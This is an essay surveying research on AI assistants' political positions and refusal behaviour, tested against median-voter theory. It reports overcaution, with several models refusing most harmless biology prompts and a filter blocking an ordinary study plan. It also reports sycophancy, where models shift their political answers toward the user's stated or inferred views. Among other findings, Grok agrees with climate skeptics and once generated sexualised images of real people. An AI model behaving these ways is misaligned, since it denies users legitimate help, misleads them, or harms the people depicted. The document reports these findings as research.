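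Some evidence fits the idea that the best assistant changes with the task. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was almost identical, between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, but Claude led on technical tasks with 4.00. Differences in quality could produce the same pattern without any midpoints. So could differences among the users surveyed, since 31.1% of Claude's were developers.

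*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) separates the effect of the task from the effect of the person. It estimates users' tastes from votes on LM Arena, then compares ways of assigning prompts to AI models. Sending each prompt to the model that suits the average user best beats always using the single most popular model 54% of the time. Also accounting for the individual user's tastes raises this to 65%. Both figures come from a statistical model of what users like, and the tastes concern responses in general, not politics or refusals. Since 54% is only slightly better than chance, the task makes a modest difference for the average user. Differences between people are larger, and a provider away from the median would depend on them to attract users.

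In all the positioning models above, a provider chooses one position and offers it to everyone. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) calls this kind of market the anonymous game and contrasts it with one in which an assistant knows the user's account and can behave differently for each person. When providers offer everyone the same behaviour, they could in theory form one cluster, form two clusters or spread widely, depending on the number of providers, how they charge and what users care about. Finding out which pattern today's assistants follow requires measurement.

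## Do today's assistants hold the same political positions?

The Hotelling-Downs model predicts that competitors will end up close to one another and that they will be at the median. Either can be true without the other. If the public's median is 50 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), assistants at 29, 30 and 31 are close together but left of the median, while assistants at 20, 50 and 80 average 50 despite being far apart. Research on "political bias" in AI often fails to distinguish the two predictions, and some of it compares models with the zero point of a test instead of with people.

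Nearly all of this research tests language models through developer interfaces, which leave out the finished products' system prompts and filters. The results therefore describe the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, and the assistants may behave somewhat differently.

### Sixty-six models and a Swiss parliament

The most direct test of both predictions comes from Switzerland. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Before the 2023 election, 184 future members of the National Council from the six main parties had filled in the questionnaire. Barmettler gave the questionnaire to 72 AI models and kept the 66 that answered enough of it. Each model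 had to reply "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0.

The agreement between two respondents is

100 × (1 − average of (a − b)² / 100²),

where a and b are their answers to the same question. Identical answers score 100, a "yes" and a "rather yes" score 93.75, and a "yes" and a "no" score 0. Because the formula squares the differences, it treats mild disagreement leniently. Two respondents who answered "rather yes" and "rather no" to every question would be on opposite sides of everything and still score 75. A score above 90 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and needs a comparison.

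In Barmettler's comparison, 19 flagship models, each from a different model family, had an average pairwise agreement score of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party. On the 100-point answer scale, this is a typical gap of about 28 points between two models and 34 between two party colleagues. Models from rival companies therefore answered slightly more alike than members of the same party.

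Barmettler drew a map of the parliament that puts members who answer alike close together, then placed the models on it. All 66 fell in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's average position. Their average was nearest to two parties around the middle, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte ("The Centre"). On the map's left-right axis, the models varied less than members of the same party did in four of the six parties. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its release was open or closed predicted its position, and newer models were no further left or right than their predecessors.

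The agreement scores suggest a position further left than the map does. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But for 37 of the 66 models it did not fall steadily from left to right, most often because they agreed most with the Green Liberals. "Centre-left" is a fair summary if the centre means the middle of the parliament, since the questionnaire study did not include ordinary voters.

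### The same models at the ballot box

Swiss citizens also vote directly on federal proposals several times a year. Barmettler gave nine flagship models the official information on 48 such votes, held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked for a yes or no. In the main version of the test, which used a short German summary, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer almost every time, leaving eight models.

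The models' agreement with the parties fell from left to right on the questionnaire, with an average rank correlation of −0.77 between a party's position and a model's agreement with it. On the referenda, the correlation was +0.34 and agreement peaked in the centre. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referenda than on the questionnaire, but agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Some of the drop occurs because the referenda allow two answers instead of four, which removes the partial credit for mild disagreement. Barmettler argues that this cannot explain the change in which parties the models agreed with most.

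The referendum results also allow a comparison with the median voter, who is on the winning side when there are only two options and opinions lie along a line. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority in 47 of the 48 votes (97.9%), while Grok 4.20 did so in 29 (60.4%). Grok voted yes just three times. These counts and the models' yes rates imply that a voter who rejected everything would have matched 26 of the results, only three fewer than Grok. They also imply that GPT-5.4 and Grok voted differently on 20 of the proposals, so the models were much less tightly clustered here than on the questionnaire.

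Memorization may partly explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect match, since its training text probably included news reports of the results. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release. Command A fell from 80% to 75% and Llama 4 Maverick from 75% to 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but eight later votes per model are too few to rule out memorization, and the figures don't cover GPT-5.4.

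Memory of the results could explain part of the shift toward centrist parties, although Barmettler argues that it could not. A model that reproduced every result would agree with each party exactly as often as the electorate did, so it would agree most with the parties that win most often. DeepSeek V3.2 is better evidence of a real shift, because it agreed with Die Mitte on 88.4% of the votes but matched the popular result on only about 70%. A model can therefore be close to a centrist party without being especially close to the median voter.

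Barmettler's preferred explanation for the conflict between the two tests is that the questionnaire covers principles, while a referendum presents a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more bills moves away from them without acquiring conservative aims. Grok fits this explanation well. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice. Mistral Large rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. But the other six models voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time, so a general tendency to reject change does not obviously explain their shift. The contrast between principles and bills is also less sharp than it sounds, since the questionnaire's 4,000-franc minimum wage is already a fairly specific proposal. Exposure to counterarguments cannot explain the shift, because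 the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries did not.

Both tests required a bare answer, without the explanations and qualifications assistants normally give. Their results also depend on Swiss parties and issues, and can vary with the language used. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it left many of the Romansh questions unanswered.

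### How far are models from the American median voter?

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models on 46 policy questions that 60,000 people had answered in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey of Americans. They told each model to pretend to be an American voter and answer with a single word, such as "support" or "oppose". They then placed people and models on the line that best summarised the differences between respondents' answers. Every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

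Aldahoul and colleagues also measured each model's position issue by issue, and by this measure the models are clearly not at the median. On their scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat, 1 is the average strong Republican, and the median voter is near 0.30. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were below 0, and only about 3% were above 1. Large majorities of the models were to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most were between the two averages.

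However, the answer depends on the role the models are asked to play. When Aldahoul and colleagues had them vote as members of Congress on 1,221 bills, their positions covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. As Supreme Court justices, most models agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees, partly because the justices decide many cases unanimously or nearly so. Individual models also changed rank between roles. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter. A model's score therefore depends as much on its assigned role as on any general outlook.

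A model can also score as moderate overall while holding positions that are not moderate. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models resemble many moderate voters, whose strong opinions also cancel out. But by their own measure of consistency, the typical model was more consistently partisan on these questions than the typical voter. They code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and take the variance, which is 0 for someone who always answers on the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter's variance is about 0.79, which corresponds to 73% of answers on one side. The models average 0.60, which corresponds to 82% and is almost the same as the 0.61 of strong partisans.

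### What the Political Compass can show

The Political Compass is a popular online test of 62 statements that scores respondents economically from left to right and socially from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave this test and two similar ones to 26 models, ten times each. On the Compass, 25 of the 26 landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, scored slightly authoritarian. When seven more models from a separate part of the study are included, 93.9% landed in that quadrant.

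This is weaker evidence of similarity than the percentage suggests, because a quadrant covers a quarter of the whole map. On an economic scale from −10 to 10, Grok 4 averaged −0.4, close to the centre, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −6.5. They are in the same quadrant, but on economics they are further apart than Grok 4 is from the middle of the right-hand half. The study also tested seven models with ten different wordings and found that more than 90% of the variation in scores came from which model was answering. The scores therefore look reliable, and the differences between the models were stable.

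The Compass cannot show whether models hold the median voter's position, because its zero point is not the median of any population. A score near zero also does not always indicate moderation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) systematically varied the wording and answer format and found that models which responded to the format instead of the content scored near zero. The larger models that had learned to follow instructions leaned libertarian-left.

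### Essays and descriptions of politicians

Users ask assistants to write something more often than to fill in a questionnaire. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore built *IssueBench* from 3,916 writing requests in real conversations, replacing the original topics with 212 political issues. A prompt might ask for a blog post about AI regulation, for example. They tested eight models from four families on a large sample of these prompts. One of the eight, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, classified each response as for the issue, against it or balanced.

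The models took almost indistinguishable mixes of stances. On the researchers' scale, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for completely different ones, the two least similar models were 0.02 apart when averaged over all issues. The largest exceptions concerned China, whose political system Alibaba's Qwen wrote about more favourably than the other models did.

Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, scoring each group's position as the share in favour minus the share against. The models were about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The voters were volunteers on a political quiz site, so they may not represent either party well,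 but the direction of the result matches Aldahoul and colleagues' survey results.

The models in that comparison date from 2024. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to the Swedish election of September 2026, using six newer models and 107 policy proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. GPT ranked the proposals much as they did but hedged more, producing mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107. Grok 4.3's positions differed more. On a scale from −2 to 2, it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five averaged +0.83. On making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

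The Swedish study is less informative about centrism. The Social Democrats, a large centre-left party, were numerically closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The method also favours parties with mild positions, because it codes each party as −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal, and a model that always wrote neutral text would be nearest to whichever party had the fewest strong opinions. The supposedly neutral prompts could include a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a favourable answer. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender, which is a progressive demand, and the repeal of the existing Gender Recognition Act, which is a conservative one. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than their distances from the parties.

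Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found more variety when they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a fresh conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was to the person. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty.

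This seems to contradict the Swiss questionnaire, where a model's country made no detectable difference. Both findings can be true, because Chinese and American companies have more reason to differ over Hong Kong activists than over Swiss wages. Buyl and colleagues' method also emphasizes contrasts, because they subtracted the average score before comparing regions and languages, which removed whatever the models have in common. Their title goes further than their evidence, since they measured the models' judgements but not the creators' views, and did not try to identify what caused the differences.

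### Do questionnaires measure anything that users meet?

Many researchers doubt that a model's questionnaire answers reveal much about its ordinary behaviour. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) notes that the Political Compass has not been scientifically validated and that its scoring rules are not public. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) objects that fixed answers limit what a model can express, and that a model may recognise a closed question as a test and answer accordingly. The language of the questions also matters. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the German voting questionnaire Wahl-O-Mat and found that switching between German and English changed two Llama 2 models' agreement with the parties by about six percentage points on average.

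A more fundamental objection is that assistants' answers depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models from five companies the same questions with different introductions. For 500 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, they recorded how often each model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers.

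| Who the asker claimed to be | Answers closer to Democrats, range across models |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A university researcher studying AI | Within 5 points of each model's figure above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence from a self-described conservative moved all six models to the Republican side. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models usually lean left in tests partly because they shift toward the views they predict an academic researcher would hold. When they asked the models to describe who was asking when a question gave no identity, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

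A smaller check in the same study limits how far this explanation applies. On the 30 most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student with homework. These introductions shifted the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative introduction did. So someone who doesn't reveal their politics would probably get answers close to the usual left-leaning ones, whether or not they sound like an academic. All six models also started from similar positions and moved in the same direction for a conservative.

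A model's scores on political tests may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. Sakhawat and colleagues had their models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles and found no significant link between a model's test scores and its errors. This is a narrow check, because a person's politics need not distort how they label an article either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared what 11 leading models reported about themselves with what they did in four tasks. The self-reports predicted only some behaviours. They failed to predict behaviour in a separate conversation when the immediate context had a strong influence, as when a model goes along with a user's opinion.

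Questionnaires allow assistants to be compared with the large numbers of voters and politicians who have answered the same questions. Essays are closer to what users see, but few voters have written a comparable set. The left-leaning result is more credible because it appears in both American surveys and realistic writing tasks. The Swiss referenda give reason not to extend it to every kind of political question.

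### Alike, but not reliably in the middle

The evidence for clustering is fairly strong. Models from competing companies give similar answers to general policy questions and write similar essays, and they often differ less than politicians from the same party. But they agree less on specific bills and on subjects where the companies' home countries disagree. Grok also differed from the other models in several of the tests, and GPT-5.4 and Grok voted differently on many Swiss proposals, which would be unlikely if every provider had settled on the same position.

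The evidence for centrism is much weaker. When models answer as voters in the United States, they take positions well to the left of the median voter, and on some issues to the left of most Democrats. Only the results on Swiss referenda suggest centrism, and even there some models matched the majority far better than others.

Hotelling-Downs logic predicts that assistants will converge on the political median of their users. If those users were representative of the public and chose assistants by their politics, a cluster to the left of the public's median would contradict the prediction, because a provider could gain users by moving toward the middle. But users may be younger, more educated or more liberal than the electorate, and they live in many countries. None of these studies measured where the median user stands, so a left-leaning cluster could be at the users' median, or providers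 could have arrived there for reasons unrelated to competition for users.

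## Do assistants refuse the same requests?

Most studies of political positions made the models choose an answer. In ordinary use an assistant can decline, and a refusal has no natural place on a left-right scale. If 0 means abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases, a 5 is a view, such as allowing abortion early in pregnancy but not later. An assistant that declines to give a view has not endorsed that compromise.

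Researchers who want a number for every reply often score a refusal as 5, the midpoint, which can make a system look centrist when its answers are not. Suppose an assistant refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gives the most restrictive answer, 0, to the other ten. With refusals scored as 5, its average is 4.5, although every answer it gave was at the extreme. Describing such a system takes two numbers, how often it answers and its average score on the questions it does answer. Both can also depend on who is asking.

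### Who gets an answer about abortion?

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured refusals and positions separately in 7,500 conversations with six systems. The five topics were abortion and Catalan independence, which are politically contested; climate change, which has a strong scientific answer; Nazism, which has a settled moral one; and pineapple on pizza, a control with nothing at stake.

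In most conversations, a scripted user chatted about the topic for seven turns and revealed a view that Timoneda had assigned at random. On abortion, these views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked a direct question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a straight answer. In the remaining conversations, the user asked without revealing a view first. Timoneda ran each combination of system, topic and type of user 50 times.

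Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each reply took a position and, if so, scored it from 0 to 10. They agreed in 93.9% of cases, and Timoneda left out the replies on which they disagreed. In a sample of 700, a human coder came within one point of the models' scores 78% of the time. Both judges were also among the six systems tested, but the main results hold with either judge alone.

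A reply counts as a refusal here if the system presents no view as its own, even if it explains both sides at length. Many of these refusals are therefore informative replies that a provider might call neutral. The table shows the results for abortion.

| System | Replies that refused to take a position | Average position when it answered, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
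| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers outside one group |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and shifted toward each user's side. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users were a mix of liberal, neutral and conservative positions that averaged out near the middle. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Grok refused liberals and conservatives about equally often, but when it answered, it favored an almost total ban with strongly conservative users and a position slightly more restrictive than the midpoint with strongly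 liberal users. Timoneda therefore describes it as accommodating conservatives only.

If refusals had been scored as 5, every system except GPT would have looked balanced. But five of the six systems answered so rarely that the figures for how often they answered are more reliable than those for what they said. Claude's average position rests on 65 answers, 48 of them to strongly conservative users. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers with the values that would most weaken the pattern, only GPT's shift toward the user's side on abortion remained.

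Gemma is also poor evidence about Google's own assistant. It is a family of models whose weights Google publishes for anyone to run. Google builds it with research and technology from Gemini, but Gemma 4 31B is a separate model from those behind the Gemini app, and Timoneda ran it locally, without the app's instructions and filters. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost every question in Barmettler's main test on Swiss referenda, so Google's caution about politics may well extend to both, but we can't infer from that how often the app would decline to discuss abortion.

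### When the topic or the release changes

Some systems responded differently on Catalan independence than on abortion. On independence, Claude refused 96% of the time whoever was asking, DeepSeek answered most users and moved toward their views, and Grok favoured keeping Catalonia in Spain whatever the user thought.

All six systems moved toward the user's taste in pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, since they can agree with people when nothing is at stake. This is convincing for Claude, which took a side on pizza 99% of the time, but less so for Mistral, which declined to take a side 58% of the time even after the user had expressed a preference.

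Every system condemned Nazism, even to users who had expressed sympathy for it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave skeptics and believers practically the same answer, which matched the scientific consensus. Timoneda counts five systems as holding firm on these settled topics. That count must include Gemma, although Gemma took a position in only 52% to 58% of its replies to skeptics. Grok was the exception on climate change, averaging 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was strongly skeptical. About a quarter of its answers to skeptics agreed with them outright and called the warming mostly natural.

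All six systems leaned to one side at some point while users were explaining their views on abortion, even those that later declined the direct question. DeepSeek's last replies before that question averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Even Gemma's replies to strongly liberal users reached 7.03 before returning to the middle. Timoneda had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that counting refusals only at the direct question misses part of what users hear. The conversations about abortion also ended with a question about gun control, which the user had not mentioned, and only Grok's answers followed the user's views on abortion.

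Grok's behaviour changed considerably between two releases. Timoneda had put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study tested Grok 4.3. Grok 3 almost never took a position until the user had pressed twice, and then it answered mainly liberals. It told each side what it wanted to hear, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 answered sooner and answered conservatives more often. Its answers to strongly liberal users fell to between 3.9 and 4.7, while strongly conservative users still got answers near the restrictive end, at 0.83. (One judge scored this comparison, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

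With refusals scored as 5, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a study that reported only this number would have found almost no change. Timoneda interprets the difference as a shift to the right, which is true of the answers to liberals. But the average answer to moderate conservatives rose from 1.9 to 3.58, so Grok did not become more restrictive with everyone. The comparison can't show whether the company intended these changes. It does show that Grok once leaned toward users on both sides and later toward users on only one, which is hard to explain as a search for the median user.

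### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Assistants also refuse tasks, and providers can be compared on how they handle requests that nearly everyone would consider harmless. Older tests of needless refusal use innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pass these tests almost perfectly, so the tests no longer reveal differences between them.

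Refusals are also easy to miscount. A common shortcut is to search for replies that open with a stock refusal phrase. By that method, GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of the study's prompts and Claude Opus 5 refused 7.0%. When two judge models read the replies, the figures were 20.9% and 11.5%, a gap just over a third as wide. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 turns requests down in a conversational tone.

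A provider can also make an assistant stricter or more lenient by adjusting its filters, without retraining the model. Its refusals are therefore much easier to change than the model's political outlook.

Refusal rates differ widely between providers on requests close to subjects that could cause mass harm. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, some harmless and others closer to dangerous work. The table shows how often selected models refused the harmless ones.

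| Model | Provider | Harmless biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 3.0% |

A biologist could have used Gemini and Grok for nearly all of these prompts, but Claude Opus 4.7 for fewer than a quarter. *RefusalBench* concludes that the provider explains more of the variation than any other factor. But models from the same provider also differ. Anthropic's rate more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's two models are more than 50 percentage points apart. Of Anthropic's 2,223 outright refusals across the whole benchmark, 2,218 gave safety policy as the main reason. The study suggests that these refusals came from a filter with a few standard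 messages, not from the models weighing each case.

GPT-5.5 is at opposite ends of the two comparisons. It refused to take a position on abortion less often than any other system Timoneda tested, but it refused most of the harmless biology prompts. A single scale of caution can't describe both results, which is one more reason to doubt that providers compete for the middle of such a scale.

### Requests that set two values against each other

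Companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but these leave many cases open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases across four providers. They took pairs of values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and had models write requests in which an assistant could not fully satisfy both. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs.

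More than 300,000 such requests went to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Another model then scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

The models also differed in how they refused. In the cases with high disagreement, OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals far more often than the other models. Claude models tended to explain their refusals or offer an alternative, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still fully complied less than 10% of the time. OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals on chemical risks than on other topics, and Claude 4 Opus gave more on biological risks because Anthropic had added a filter to it. The filter blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, an ordinary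 university subject.

Some differences concerned taste more than danger. Three Claude models declined a grieving user's request for a letter in the voice of their late father as too personal. Gemini and Grok wrote a dark comedy routine about suicide for another user. When an undecided voter asked whom to choose for president, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, though most other models gave a clearly different kind of answer.

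Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often disagreed with at least nine of the other eleven models. That measure is somewhat unfair to Grok. If all five Claude models share a habit, none of them can count as an outlier, because each agrees with four others, while Grok 4 was the only Grok model tested. The test also included only one Gemini model, which did not stand out as Grok did, so the measure is still somewhat informative.

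Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to provoke conflict and kept the ones that did, so they are not a sample of what people ask. Their method also left out many requests that all providers would probably refuse, because the models that generated the scenarios often declined to write anything truly dangerous. So the study shows that providers differ in hard cases, but not how much they differ overall.

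It also raises a problem for any theory in which a provider picks a position, because even a detailed written position gives a provider only approximate control over its assistants. OpenAI trained its five models to follow the same published document, yet they disagreed strongly with one another in 26,295 cases. When three models judged whether OpenAI's answers complied with that document, any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. All five OpenAI models did refuse to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the document as permitting it.

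### Sexual content for adults

Sexual content is a clearer case of deliberate choice, because companies write explicit rules about it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans sexually explicit content from Claude, including depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes and "erotic chats", with no exception for adults or fiction.

Grok is made by SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to undress real people in images, depict people's likenesses pornographically or sexualise children, but it has no general ban on sexual content for adults. In its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, SpaceXSI warns users that some features may produce "sexual situations". When Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, tested Grok in January, it found companion characters that engaged in uncensored erotic roleplay, sometimes with teenagers'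 accounts.

Google's policy on sexual content is closer to Anthropic's. Techweez (2026) reports that Google's usage policy keeps Gemini from producing sexually explicit images, and that Google and OpenAI both generally prohibit explicit sexual content.

OpenAI planned to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica but has not done so. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to letting people create "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping its protections against real harm. That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for age-verified adults. Fortune (2025) noted that demand was clearly large for romantic and sexual chatbots and that rivals, including xAI, had already introduced them. But OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves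 erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the opposition came from the company's staff, advisers and investors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

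Three of the four large American providers restrict this content and one largely permits it. That looks more like differentiation than like two candidates meeting at the median. Elon Musk has defended Grok's approach on business grounds by citing VHS and Betamax, rival videotape formats of the 1970s and 1980s. According to a popular account, which may or may not be true, VHS won partly because it carried pornography. The argument is that a product can gain by serving customers its competitors turn away.

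### Does the worst case set the rules?

The median-voter account assumes that a provider counts satisfied users. A provider might instead worry mainly about the single reply that ends up in a headline or a courtroom. Suppose a stricter rule would turn away n harmless requests a month, each costing the provider c in lost business, and would lower the monthly chance of a scandal by p. If a scandal would cost L, the provider gains from the stricter rule when

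p × L > n × c.

With two million needless refusals at 5 cents each, the right-hand side is $100,000 a month. If the rule reduces the chance of a $50 million scandal by one percentage point, the left-hand side is $500,000, so the provider adopts it. The median user's preferences affect the calculation only through the small cost c, so the rule would still pay even if nine in ten users disliked it.

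In a variant of this account, providers try to limit the anger of the most offended group. Suppose 60% of users want a clear statement in favour of abortion rights, but the statement would enrage a fifth of the public. A provider courting the majority would make the statement, while one trying to minimise the strongest anger would decline, even though declining mildly annoys nearly everyone. Timoneda makes a related argument about the drawbacks of each response: people can quote a direct answer as the company's own position, an assistant that agrees with everyone looks manipulative once they notice, and a refusal avoids both problems but is less helpful.

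The refusals in biology fit the worst-case account well. The typical user is unlikely to want an assistant to reject three quarters of harmless research questions, but one answer that helped someone make a weapon could be catastrophic. Anthropic also lets life scientists and security researchers apply for access with adjusted safeguards, which suggests that it sets its default rule for the most dangerous person who might be asking and relaxes it once it knows more about the user. The same reasoning could explain why several of the stricter models are also the more capable ones, since a weak model can do less damage. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale, where larger models refused a harmless programming question that contained the word "unsafe" but the "mini" versions did not.

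Fear of scandal also explains OpenAI's retreat from erotica more easily than the median user's preferences do. The company had identified a demand and proposed to limit the feature to verified adults, so users who disliked it could have ignored it. The people who stopped it were not ordinary customers, and their objections may have concerned harm to users as much as publicity. The episode is therefore evidence against simple vote-seeking, but it doesn't prove that fear of scandal decided the matter.

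Grok is the closest to a direct test, because its provider had a scandal. In the first days of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, on X. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the French government called some of the content "clearly illegal". Within two weeks the company had tightened its rules for images, and nothing suggests that its median user's tastes had changed by then.

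But it only partly tightened them. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a platform that still embraced adult themes, with Musk defending nudity of "imaginary adult humans" by comparing it to films for adults. SpaceXSI banned the kind of content that had caused the outrage but kept the rest of what set its product apart. A provider that feared scandal above all would presumably have followed its competitors and dropped sexual content entirely.

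Political answers are also hard for the worst-case account to explain. Timoneda argues that a partisan answer does more harm to a large provider because more people are watching it. But OpenAI's model was the least reluctant of the six to discuss abortion, when OpenAI's audience, one of the largest of any provider, should have made it among the most reluctant. OpenAI also loosened its rules in 2025, which is not what the account predicts for a company that minimises its exposure. One possible reply is that refusals can cause scandals too. People post screenshots of absurd ones, and critics can present a refusal to discuss a political subject as censorship. If so, avoiding the worst case no longer clearly requires caution.

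Worst-case reasoning also doesn't imply that all providers will refuse the same things. In the example above, a provider that would lose only $5 million in a scandal gains just $50,000 a month from the stricter rule and is better off without it, even though it has the same users. Anthropic may have more to lose from a scandal than the company behind Grok, because Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and Grok's maker has built its own on having fewer restrictions. But this explanation is circular if we infer each provider's fear of scandal from how much it refuses. Testing it would require a separate measure of what a scandal costs each company, such as the customers or contracts it lost after an earlier one.

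Providers may also refuse requests because they believe the harm is real, regardless of publicity. Google and xAI would presumably suffer as badly as Anthropic if their models helped someone make a biological weapon, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 rejected fewer than 4% of the harmless biology prompts. Google and xAI may be better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones, or they may judge the danger to be smaller. Such differences in judgement would lead companies to refuse different requests even if they had the same users and the same fear of bad publicity.

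## Where in the making of an assistant are preferences counted like votes?

A provider counts preferences when it trains the model. It collects many judgements about which answers are better and combines them into one way of answering. Training therefore resembles an election more than the product market does, since in the market users who dislike the majority's assistant can pick another. The result depends on how training combines the judgements, which answers are compared and who judges them.

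### From comparisons to one policy

The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
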